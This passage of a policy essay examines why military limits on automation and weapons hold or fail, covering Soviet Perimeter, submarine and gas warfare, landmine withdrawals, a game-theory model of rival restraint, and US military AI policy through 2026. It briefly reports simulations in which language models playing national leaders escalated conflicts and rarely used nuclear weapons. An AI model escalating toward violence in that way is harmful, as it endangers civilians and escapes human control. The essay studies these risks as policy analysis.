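A few officers in a bunker therefore replaced the whole leadership, and the people at the silos no longer had a role. Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom the bunker officers had to refuse. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes them as duty officers who might one day have to make "a doomsday decision".

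An earlier plan also left out the human crew. Once the leadership had activated the system, it would have launched the command rockets by itself unless it received an order to stop within a set time. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the sensors for an automatic trigger. The director of his institute and the Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry both approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, so a general, rather than the designers, insisted on a human crew. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the decision took into account that the program might be impossible to stop once it was running.

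Surikov said that Korobushin had persuaded Akhromeev to reject the automatic trigger. But nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same American researchers that the Soviet Union had a system in place that would launch all its remaining missiles automatically, and that it was switched off in peacetime. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, also described an automatic launch. Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s in which the automatic mode appears as an idea that never gained enough support among the leadership, and concludes that the system never operated that way. These documents make Surikov's account the more likely one.

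Akhromeev's decision is an unusually pure case of military self-restraint, because no treaty required it, the public did not know about it, and the enemy could not reward it. He gave up some certainty of retaliation to keep control over the weapons, but a bunker crew preserved most of the deterrent.

Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed people involved in Perimeter, suggested to KPBS (2009) that it made the world safer. Leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real, because they no longer had to retaliate before they died. That argument is plausible, though by Podvig's account the Soviet procedure already involved waiting for explosions. The Soviets lost much of the benefit by keeping Perimeter secret. Even George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it came into service, did not know about it. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson,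 2009), Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems, called Perimeter "very, very nice" but thought keeping it secret was utter stupidity, because it could only deter an enemy who had heard of it.

### A law for interceptors that nobody built

In the United States, Congress ruled out automatic fire in one kind of missile defence. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative included plans for space weapons that would destroy Soviet missiles in their boost phase, the few minutes while their engines burn. Critics, including computer scientists, argued that this left too little time for human decisions and that nobody could adequately test the software.

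Section 224 of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids any federal agency to plan, fund or support the development of command systems that would let such defences fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The ban covers development as well as use, so in that respect it is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets laboratories experiment freely.

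The section was still in the government's compilation of the act in February 2025. It has lasted more than 37 years, but it has been easy to keep because the United States has never deployed boost-phase interceptors. President Trump's Golden Dome programme could deploy them. General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that he did not yet know whether the military could build them affordably in large numbers. He said he would not put them into production unless it could (Defense One, 2026).

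If the interceptors go ahead, the section's wording will matter for the first time. An "appropriate level of authority" could be a junior officer at a console. Lawyers might also argue that a commander makes the required decision by switching the system on at the start of a crisis, hours before any launch. The section covers only the boost and post-boost phases, so it has never applied to Patriot, which engages missiles near the end of their flight.

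### Submarines: a clear rule that failed at once

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was near enough and the weather was good enough. Governments restated these rules in a separate protocol in 1936, which dozens of states accepted, including Germany.

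For submariners, the rule removed most of a submarine's usefulness. A submarine survives by hiding, and it has no room for a merchant crew. If it surfaced to give a warning, a single gun on the merchant ship could sink it. Germany began the war in 1939 with orders that largely followed the protocol, but loosened them within months and abandoned nearly all restraint in 1940.

The American case is starker, because the United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over German submarine attacks on merchant ships. On December 7, 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. The historian Joel Holwitt has shown that naval officers had been discussing this for months. They saw that Japan depended on imported oil and food, and that submarines were well suited to cutting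 off those supplies. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost in the war.

The navies that broke the protocol faced few consequences. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated it. But the tribunal did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

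The rule failed even though it was clear and widely accepted. In the American case, officers had planned to discard it before the war began, so it did not erode gradually as each side answered the other's violations. A limit is at risk when a service's war plans assume that it will not apply.

### Gas: a weaker rule that held

Poison gas had a similar legal history but the opposite result. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, but many governments reserved the right to reply in kind, and the United States had not ratified it. The main powers entered the Second World War with stocks of gas, and many people expected gas attacks on cities from the air. Yet no army in Europe used gas on the battlefield on a large scale. Germany had no general moral objection to killing with gas, since it murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

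The usual explanation is fear of retaliation. Churchill and Roosevelt both publicly threatened to answer gas with gas. The strongest evidence for this view is that Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offered a different explanation in his 1995 book *Cooperation Under Fire*, which compares submarine warfare, the bombing of cities and the use of gas. He argues that every military organisation has a culture, meaning its beliefs about how wars should be won, which shapes the weapons it trains with and the plans it gives its political leaders. In wartime, leaders mostly choose among those plans. Germany's submarine officers believed that sinking merchant ships could win a war, and pressed for fewer restrictions. The British navy was built around battleships and had given little thought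 to using submarines against merchant ships, so Britain held back longer. Most officers associated gas with the static trench warfare they wanted to avoid repeating. It also slowed the attackers' own troops, who had to fight in masks, and few commanders had made it part of their plans.

Legro finds that culture explains the three cases better than legal rules or the balance of military advantage. This is persuasive when submarines and gas are compared, because the submarine rule failed although it was at least as specific as the gas ban, which held despite having more loopholes. The influence of culture is harder to separate from fear of retaliation. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a dispassionate study of using gas against Germany. They advised against it because it would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate, an answer consistent with both explanations.

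Military culture is also a limited safeguard. In 1940 the British planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed on the beaches, despite the army's dislike of gas. The Italian and Japanese cases suggest that some armies used gas readily when it was safe to do so. Culture and fear of retaliation probably both mattered. Officers who disliked gas had not prepared to use it well, and leaders did not order its use because they feared retaliation.

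If Legro is even partly right, how officers train is a better guide to whether a limit will last than the text of the limit. A force that builds its tactics around weapons that choose their own targets will have the same reason as the submariners to resent a restriction.

### Blinding lasers: a ban that left the useful lasers alone

Governments occasionally ban a weapon before armies have used it widely. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty behind the present Geneva talks, adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. China was then offering to export a laser that could injure eyes at long range, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted one.

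The Pentagon at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers because it worried about losing the lasers that measure distance and guide bombs, which can also damage eyes. Negotiators solved the problem by banning only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, and they excluded blindness that results incidentally from other legitimate uses of lasers. In September 1995, a month before the conference adopted the protocol, Defence Secretary William Perry prohibited American forces from using lasers designed to blind permanently. The Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser soon afterwards.

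This is a better example of restraint than the Chinese proposal on autonomous weapons, because the Army gave up something it was about to buy. But it gave up little, since soldiers could already disable an enemy with a rifle, and American pilots and gunners could be blinded by such lasers too. There is no well-established case of a state using a banned laser in war. The ban has held partly because negotiators limited it to the kind of laser that armies needed least. Lasers that only dazzle people temporarily are still legal, and in February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of using a laser that briefly blinded some Filipino sailors.

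### Landmines: leaving before the war

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The American Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, above all to defend South Korea, and the United States never joined. Finland's military also valued them as a cheap way to defend the country's border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long. The Finnish government joined anyway in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines over the next few years.

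Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthened the Finnish military's old argument, because Russian troops used mines extensively and attacked on foot in large numbers. In November 2024 General Janne Jaakkola, the commander of Finland's armed forces, said that Finland should consider bringing the mines back. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention to give their forces more freedom in how they defended NATO's eastern border. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on December 27, 2025, Finland's on January 10, 2026 and Poland's on February 20.

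These countries kept the limit while they thought a Russian invasion unlikely, and dropped it when that changed. Unlike Stark's order, their withdrawals were legal and public, and followed votes in their parliaments. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the convention, so the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals. In Finland, politicians had originally chosen the limit, and once they shared their generals' fears, hardly anyone in the defence establishment had a professional interest in defending it.

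The convention's rules on withdrawal also affected the timing. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters meant this to stop governments from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But the rule gave a government that feared an invasion a reason to leave while still at peace. Directive 3000.09 takes the opposite approach, with a waiver that makes its senior reviews easiest to skip in a war.

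## When can a limit survive competition between rivals?

Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave up their ban on landmines because they feared a Russian invasion. Marshal Akhromeev kept human officers in charge of the Soviet Union's backup launch system although no treaty required it. The rival's behaviour mattered a great deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second. A small model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show why.

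### Two rivals and one limit

Suppose that two rival states have the same limit on some military use of AI. Each has to decide whether to keep it or drop it, without knowing what the other will do. Three quantities matter:

- *a* is what a state gains by dropping the limit while its rival keeps it.
- *c* is the harm a state suffers from its own system's failures after dropping the limit, such as shooting down its own aircraft.
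- *d* is what a state loses by keeping the limit after its rival has dropped it.

If both states keep the limit, nothing changes and each scores 0. If only one drops it, that state scores *a* − *c* and the other scores −*d*. If both drop it, their advantages cancel out but each still suffers its own system's failures, so each scores −*c*.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
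| State keeps the limit | 0 | −*d* |
| State drops the limit | *a* − *c* | −*c* |

A state controls only its own row, so it compares the two scores in each column. If the rival keeps the limit, the state does better by keeping it too when 0 > *a* − *c*, that is, when *c* > *a*. If the rival drops the limit, the state does better by keeping it when −*d* > −*c*, that is, when *c* > *d*.

When *c* exceeds both *a* and *d*, each state is better off keeping the limit whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty or even a promise from the other.

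When *a* and *d* both exceed *c*, each state does best to drop the limit whatever its rival does. Both end up with −*c*, although both would have had 0 if they had kept the limit. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will keep the limit still gains by dropping its own.

When *c* is greater than *a* but less than *d*, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Let *p* be one state's estimate of the probability that its rival will keep the limit. Keeping the limit scores −(1 − *p*)*d* on average, and dropping it scores *pa* − *c*. Keeping it is better when *p* is greater than (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *a*).

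If instead *a* exceeds *c* but *c* exceeds *d*, each state would like to be the only one to drop the limit. The likely result is that one state has the new system and the other does not.

### Three invented examples

The numbers below are invented. They show how the reasoning works, and anyone who disagrees with them can put in others.

| Use of AI | *a* | *c* | *d* | Drop while rival keeps | Keep while rival drops | Both drop |
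|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated nuclear launch | 1 | 100 | 1 | −99 | −1 | −100 |
| Drones under jamming | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Target recommendation | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 | −5 | −3 |

Automated launch would add little for a nuclear power whose submarines could survive an attack, and a malfunction could start a nuclear war. Such a state loses at most 1 by keeping the limit and 99 or 100 by dropping it, so it has no reason to automate just because its rival has. This result depends on *d*, the loss from keeping the limit when the rival drops it, being small. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the more confident countries are in their ability to strike back after an attack, the less likely they should be to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI. A state without that confidence might put *d* at 150. It would then keep the limit only if it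 thought the chance of its rival doing the same was at least about one in three.

A rule that an operator must approve each drone strike becomes a severe disadvantage when the enemy jams the radio link, because drones that wait for approval stop being useful. A small drone's mistake usually does little harm to its owner, so *c* is only 1. A state that drops the rule scores 4 instead of 0 if its rival keeps the rule, and −1 instead of −6 if its rival drops it too. Both states therefore drop the rule and score −1 each, though both would have scored 0 if they had kept it.

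Suppose officers must check each target that software recommends against evidence from another source. Skipping the check saves time, but bad targets waste ammunition and are sometimes friendly troops. A state would rather keep the check as long as its rival does. If the rival skips it and attacks faster, however, keeping it scores −5 and skipping it scores −3. The state will keep the check only if *p*, the probability that its rival keeps it, is above (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two-thirds. If the state puts that probability at 60%, it will drop the check.

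Governments can change some of these numbers. If testing showed that the software failed more often than people had thought, raising *c* from 3 to 4, a one-in-three chance would be enough to make keeping the check worthwhile. Engineers can change them too. If every drone had a fibre-optic link that jamming cannot cut, as some Russian drones do, armed forces would gain very little by dropping the approval rule, and *a* and *d* might both fall below *c*.

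Officials often argue about these quantities without naming them. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, was worried about *d* in 2016 when he asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went to "Terminators" that made faster decisions, "even if they're bad", as Scharre (2021) recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. In other words, *d* is greater than *c*. That may well be true of small drones under jamming, but it is a poor rule for military AI in general, because *c* is greater than *d* for a nuclear trigger.

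### Which agreements have held

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and conclude that an agreement has to be both desirable and feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning its cruelty, its danger to civilians or its tendency to destabilise relations, and military value counts for most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons. In the model's terms, *a* and *d* are much larger for nuclear weapons.

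An agreement is more feasible if everyone understands what it forbids, states can comply with it and check on each other, and only a few states need to take part. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on a whole weapon have usually lasted better than rules that allow some uses, such as the rules on submarine warfare. This suggests that a ban on automated nuclear launch is more likely to last than a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". But states may accept whole bans mainly for weapons they can do without, so these bans may last partly because the weapons have little military value. Several missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked for years despite their complicated rules. They needed only two parties, and they limited what each side built in peacetime, which is easier to restrain than what it does in a war.

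An agreement's legal status seems to make little difference to whether a limit lasts, while fear of enemy retaliation matters much more. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 by the political scientist James Morrow. He found that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and wrote that "unilateral restraint is rare".

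This is more discouraging for some self-imposed limits than for others. Many of the laws of war protect the enemy's soldiers and civilians, so a state gets little in return for obeying them if its enemy doesn't. A limit that prevents friendly fire protects the state that keeps it. The US Air Force did not need Iraq's cooperation when it barred the Army's Patriot batteries from firing without its approval in 2003. Retaliation can also make a state restrain itself without any agreement. In the First World War, the enemy in effect raised *c* for Germany's sawback bayonet, and Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one.

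A state may also break a limit by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side restored the limit. Autonomous weapons could cause the same problem, since a rival may not be able to tell whether a drone that hit an off-limits target malfunctioned or followed orders.

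### Hard to check and easy to undo

Arms inspectors have traditionally measured physical things. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are learning to examine the inside of neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

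Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. This is especially hard for targeting software, because a rival who learned how the software recognises a tank would also learn how to disguise one.

Lamberth and Scharre discuss four ways to check limits on military AI, and all of them have weaknesses:

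- Inspectors could examine the software itself, but its owner could update it as soon as they left. Engineers could build the permitted software into chips that nobody can rewrite, or install devices that report any change. A routine update on the eve of a war might then look like cheating.
- States could limit visible features instead. For example, they could ban all small armed drones whatever software the drones carry. That would be much easier to check, but armies would have to give up remotely piloted drones as well.
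- States could agree on how systems behave in public, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to another ship. A software update could change the behaviour overnight, and the method is useless for anything that happens inside a command post.
- States could track the specialised chips on which companies train large models. A trained model needs far less computing power to run, though, so this would do little about a targeting program that already exists.

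The most ambitious verification plans concern civilian AI rather than weapons. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many ideal tools aren't yet feasible, but think that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. Inspections could work for a limit on training very large models, but they would not reveal whether an officer checks a target before approving it.

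*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and rates it as harder on most of them, partly because companies would keep developing AI for profit even if armed forces stopped. The ratings are the author's own judgments, and a limit on military use doesn't require companies to stop developing AI. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the old rules on aircraft and submarines failed because of how those weapons worked in battle, not because states were unable to restrict civilian use.

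Limits that are hard to verify do not always need verification. Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival probably couldn't observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command. This hardly matters for automated launch, since a state with secure nuclear forces is better off keeping people in charge whatever its rival does. AI that filters warnings or drafts options is more useful, and its failures are less obviously catastrophic. The incentives there may be closer to those for target recommendation, where each state has to trust the other.

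Verification also affects how long a state can profit from cheating. Suppose the drone example repeats every month and one state secretly drops the approval rule. It scores 4 a month until its rival notices and drops the rule too, after which both score −1 a month. One month of undetected cheating takes four months of losses to cancel out, and a year takes four years. Quick detection can therefore preserve a limit that would otherwise collapse, provided both states expect the rivalry to last. States in the middle of a war may not look even four months ahead.

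A state that can lift its own restriction within days risks less by keeping it, because it won't be the only one restricted for long. In the target example, if this reduced *d* from 5 to 2.5, then *c* would exceed both *a* and *d*, and each state would keep the check regardless of what its rival did. But a rival that knows the restriction can be lifted so quickly has less reason to believe a promise to keep it.

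### When states get the numbers wrong

In the model, each state knows the other's numbers, but a real state has to guess. Suppose both states have the numbers for target recommendation, so each would keep the check if the other did. But each thinks the other would gain 4 by dropping it alone, when the true figure is 2. Each then wrongly expects the other to drop the check whatever happens, so both drop it and score −3.

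The American analysts Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours international controls on AI because it intends to cheat. They write that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They also think that China is behind in key areas and would gain by slowing everyone else down. If they are right, a model that gives both sides the same numbers is misleading.

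Those who distrust China cite its record on trade agreements, German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet behaviour in nuclear arms control. This evidence justifies suspicion but does not establish what China intends. China is supposedly using agreements to lure rivals into limits, yet it declined to sign the last two summit declarations on military AI. The point about enforcement also applies more to treaties than to internal rules, which a president can rescind in a sentence, as President Trump did with Biden's memorandum on AI.

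States may also misjudge the harm from their own systems. Armed forces are used to accidents. According to Scharre, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to combat from 2006 to 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. He adds that nobody knows a new technology's accident rate in advance, and that institutions under pressure to deliver can distort their own view of the risk. A commander who underestimates *c* will think that dropping a limit is safer than it is.

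Most seriously, a government may leave harm to civilians out of *c*. Suppose only 1 of the 3 points in the target example represents wasted ammunition and friendly casualties, and the other 2 represent dead civilians on the enemy's side. A government that ignores those civilians sees *c* as 1, which is less than both *a* and *d*, so it will drop the check however much it trusts its rival. Courts, allies and voters can make a government take these deaths into account, but only if they learn about them.

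### Building confidence

Many researchers propose confidence-building measures, which are less demanding than arms control. States began using these measures in the Cold War to share information and make military activity more transparent. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested adapting them to military AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who are more pessimistic, reach a similar view. They write that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", partly because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. Conditions for formal treaties are poor, since New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

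The most specific proposal is Lamberth and Scharre's agreement on incidents involving autonomous vessels, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its rules would cover behaviour that both sides can see, so neither would have to open its software to the other. *Trust by Design?* (2025) proposes that states, above all the United States and China, exchange declarations of principles, notify each other of incidents and set up joint verification.

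Notifying a rival of an incident might stop the rival from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. It would also give both sides better information about *c*. Experiments can provide this information too, without anyone revealing a secret. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which language models playing national leaders tended to escalate conflicts and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The models in the earliest of these studies are now old, but a Chinese or Russian laboratory can repeat such tests on newer ones and doesn't have to rely on an American account of the results.

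A state also has a selfish reason to help its rival avoid accidents, because a missile launched by mistake in Russia could land in the United States. Adding this risk to the basic model does not change whether a state should keep its own limit, since the state suffers from its rival's failures with or without it. But it can make sharing safety techniques with the rival worthwhile.

In the model, confidence-building works only where the obstacle is a lack of trust. It could raise *p* above two-thirds in the target example. It would not help with drones under jamming, where a state gains by dropping the approval rule even if it is certain that its rival will keep it.

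Very little of this has happened between governments. According to CIGI, a global commission of experts called in September 2025 for a permanent multilateral dialogue on military AI. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. UNIDIR (2026) mentions US–China contacts as a source of good practice, but these are unofficial and run through Tsinghua University in Beijing. The academics involved can work out possible terms for an incident agreement, but they can't promise that a navy will follow them.

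### Is there an arms race at all?

Ruben Brekelmans, as Dutch defence minister, described limits on military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*. Sceptics think this kind of language assumes too much. Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon. He also applies a standard definition of an arms race, in which military spending grows by more than 10% a year instead of the usual 4 or 5%. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is too old to show what is happening now, but the argument that AI isn't a weapon doesn't depend on it.

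CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading companies compete for profit and do not build weapons, and that people can choose statistics to support almost any story about who is ahead. The point about statistics is good, but the one about companies is weaker, because several AI companies have partnered with defence contractors, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

If the sceptics are right, *d* is often smaller than officials assume. Armed forces use AI for jobs such as predicting when a truck will need repair, and a state loses little if its rival does this first. Talk of a race can then do harm by convincing both governments that *d* is large, so that they give up a limit they could have kept. Scharre similarly advises governments to avoid claims of an arms race, because such claims may encourage other countries to cut corners on testing.

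He still thinks the competition could do harm. One state's faster weapons make others less secure, so the others automate to keep up, and they may all end up in wars that people can't easily control or stop. He compares this with financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by halting trade automatically when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt two armies in the same way.

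A state can also skimp on safety without pressure from a foreign competitor. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during its development, killing 30 service members. Under time pressure, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused the April 2000 crash, which killed 19 of the 30. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, which an agreement with a rival would not have changed.

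## What has happened to American limits since 2025?

The Osprey's managers skipped tests because of a funding deadline, not pressure from a rival. Much of the recent pressure on American limits has also come from Washington, where President Trump and Defence Secretary Hegseth have told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. By early December 2026 they did not appear to have changed the text of Directive 3000.09. But they had cut the staff who apply rules like it, rescinded other rules, and ordered a new version of the directive, which is now overdue.

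### The people who do the checking

Hegseth began by removing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, a month after taking office. He said he did not want military lawyers to act as roadblocks. Lawyers in those services check new weapons against the law of war, and the directive requires that check even when the Deputy Secretary waives the senior reviews. That rule has not changed, but a lawyer who doubts that a weapon is lawful may now hesitate to say so in writing.

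In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and described part of its work as redundant. The office independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In June the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

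The services still run their own tests, and the directive still requires them to test weapons against an enemy who adapts. Fewer people outside the services now check whether those tests were hard enough. Having fewer outside reviewers probably matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others, because their worst failures tend to come in situations the developers did not foresee.

The deepest cut was to civilian protection. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, meant to reduce the number of civilians its operations kill and to be fully in effect by the end of 2025. The main centre for this work had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by December, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

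The Pentagon's inspector general found in a May 2026 evaluation (DoD OIG, 2026) that the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of fiscal 2025, and that 133 of the planned actions were incomplete, The Intercept reported. Congress had made the programme mandatory, so the department may be breaking federal law by shutting parts of it down, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

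Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme. This is the clearest public case since 2025 of officers defending a safeguard and their civilian superior removing it. Rose and Allam write that the military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and that the reaction may lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme. Some of those deaths occurred in a war with Iran, so the cuts can't explain them all.

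The programme may matter as much as Directive 3000.09 does for targeting software, even though the programme was never a limit on AI specifically. The directive excludes software that is not a weapon. If such a program recommends a bad target and an officer approves it, the mistake is discovered only if somebody later investigates who died. Without a database of past cases, it is hard to learn whether strikes that used AI went wrong more often than others.

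Hegseth's general cuts to civilian jobs can't explain how much the testing office and the civilian-protection centre lost. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, puts the general cuts at about 78,000 positions in 2025, some 10% of the civilian workforce. The testing office's cut was about five times as deep, and the civilian-protection centre lost more than three-quarters of its people.

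### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum called the Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October, he called for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force, set new timelines for development, and told the department to measure how much each new tool helps its mission.

The strategy left in place the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", although critics have suggested otherwise. That requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which stays in force until the Pentagon's leaders replace or cancel it. In June a Pentagon official cited the directive to NOTUS as current policy, and Trump ordered an update of it the same month, which would make little sense if Hegseth had already cancelled it.

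The January strategy did change the text of other limits. Since 2021 the Pentagon has used "Responsible AI" to mean putting its ethical principles into practice. According to GAO, the strategy extends the term to include using models free from supplier conditions that might limit lawful military uses. Hegseth also told the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which oversees AI, to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Liang thinks the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

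The most concrete instruction required companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The law forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to take precautions, but it does not expressly require a person to approve each strike. A company that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore has no say if the Pentagon later decides that strikes don't need human approval.

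### The dispute with Anthropic

One American supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use the model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 it rejected contract changes that would have removed these restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run a weapon with no person involved, so the refusal rested largely on the state of the technology. Admiral Bradley, who wants confidence in a weapon before anyone uses it, has made much the same argument.

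Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to do either, and that the law and department policy already addressed both. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that at some point a company has to trust the military to do the right thing.

On weapons, the appeal to policy was a weaker assurance than it seemed, because Directive 3000.09 requires review of fully autonomous weapons but does not forbid them. The Pentagon could also rewrite the directive at any time, and three months later Trump told it to do so.

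OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published some of the wording. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because the directive requires judgment rather than "human control", lawyers could argue that this clause excludes very little. OpenAI addressed part of this concern by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes to them would not loosen it.

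The Pentagon refused to rule out something it said it had no intention of doing, probably in part because it wanted to keep the option. A promise not to build a weapon constrains a military that later wants it, and Hegseth plainly expects to want more autonomy. The Pentagon probably also objected to a supplier having any say over operations, since a company that can forbid one use in a contract might try to forbid another in the middle of a war. Whether the Pentagon accepts the same limit from Congress would be a better test of how much it wants the option, because Congress is not a supplier.

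In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on American systems. Liang calls the government's actions against the company unprecedented. They came while Claude was reportedly still helping to select targets in Iran.

The Pentagon had issued its designations under two different laws, and two courts have disagreed about them. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 the company asked the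 full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two courts were deciding how far the government may go in punishing a supplier. Neither had to decide whether the armed forces may use a language model in a fully autonomous weapon. So if the September ruling survives, a company that insists on its own limits risks more than losing one contract, but the Pentagon's obligations will not change.

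### Trump's memorandum of June 5

In June, Trump made the Pentagon's position on suppliers government policy in a memorandum, NSPM-11. He told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. He also ordered them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his AI policy. An agency may waive this requirement for up to a year, but it must report the waiver in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

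The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear in the memorandum. "Appropriate human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with little regard for it. Trump's standard for the government's own AI is that it be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed".

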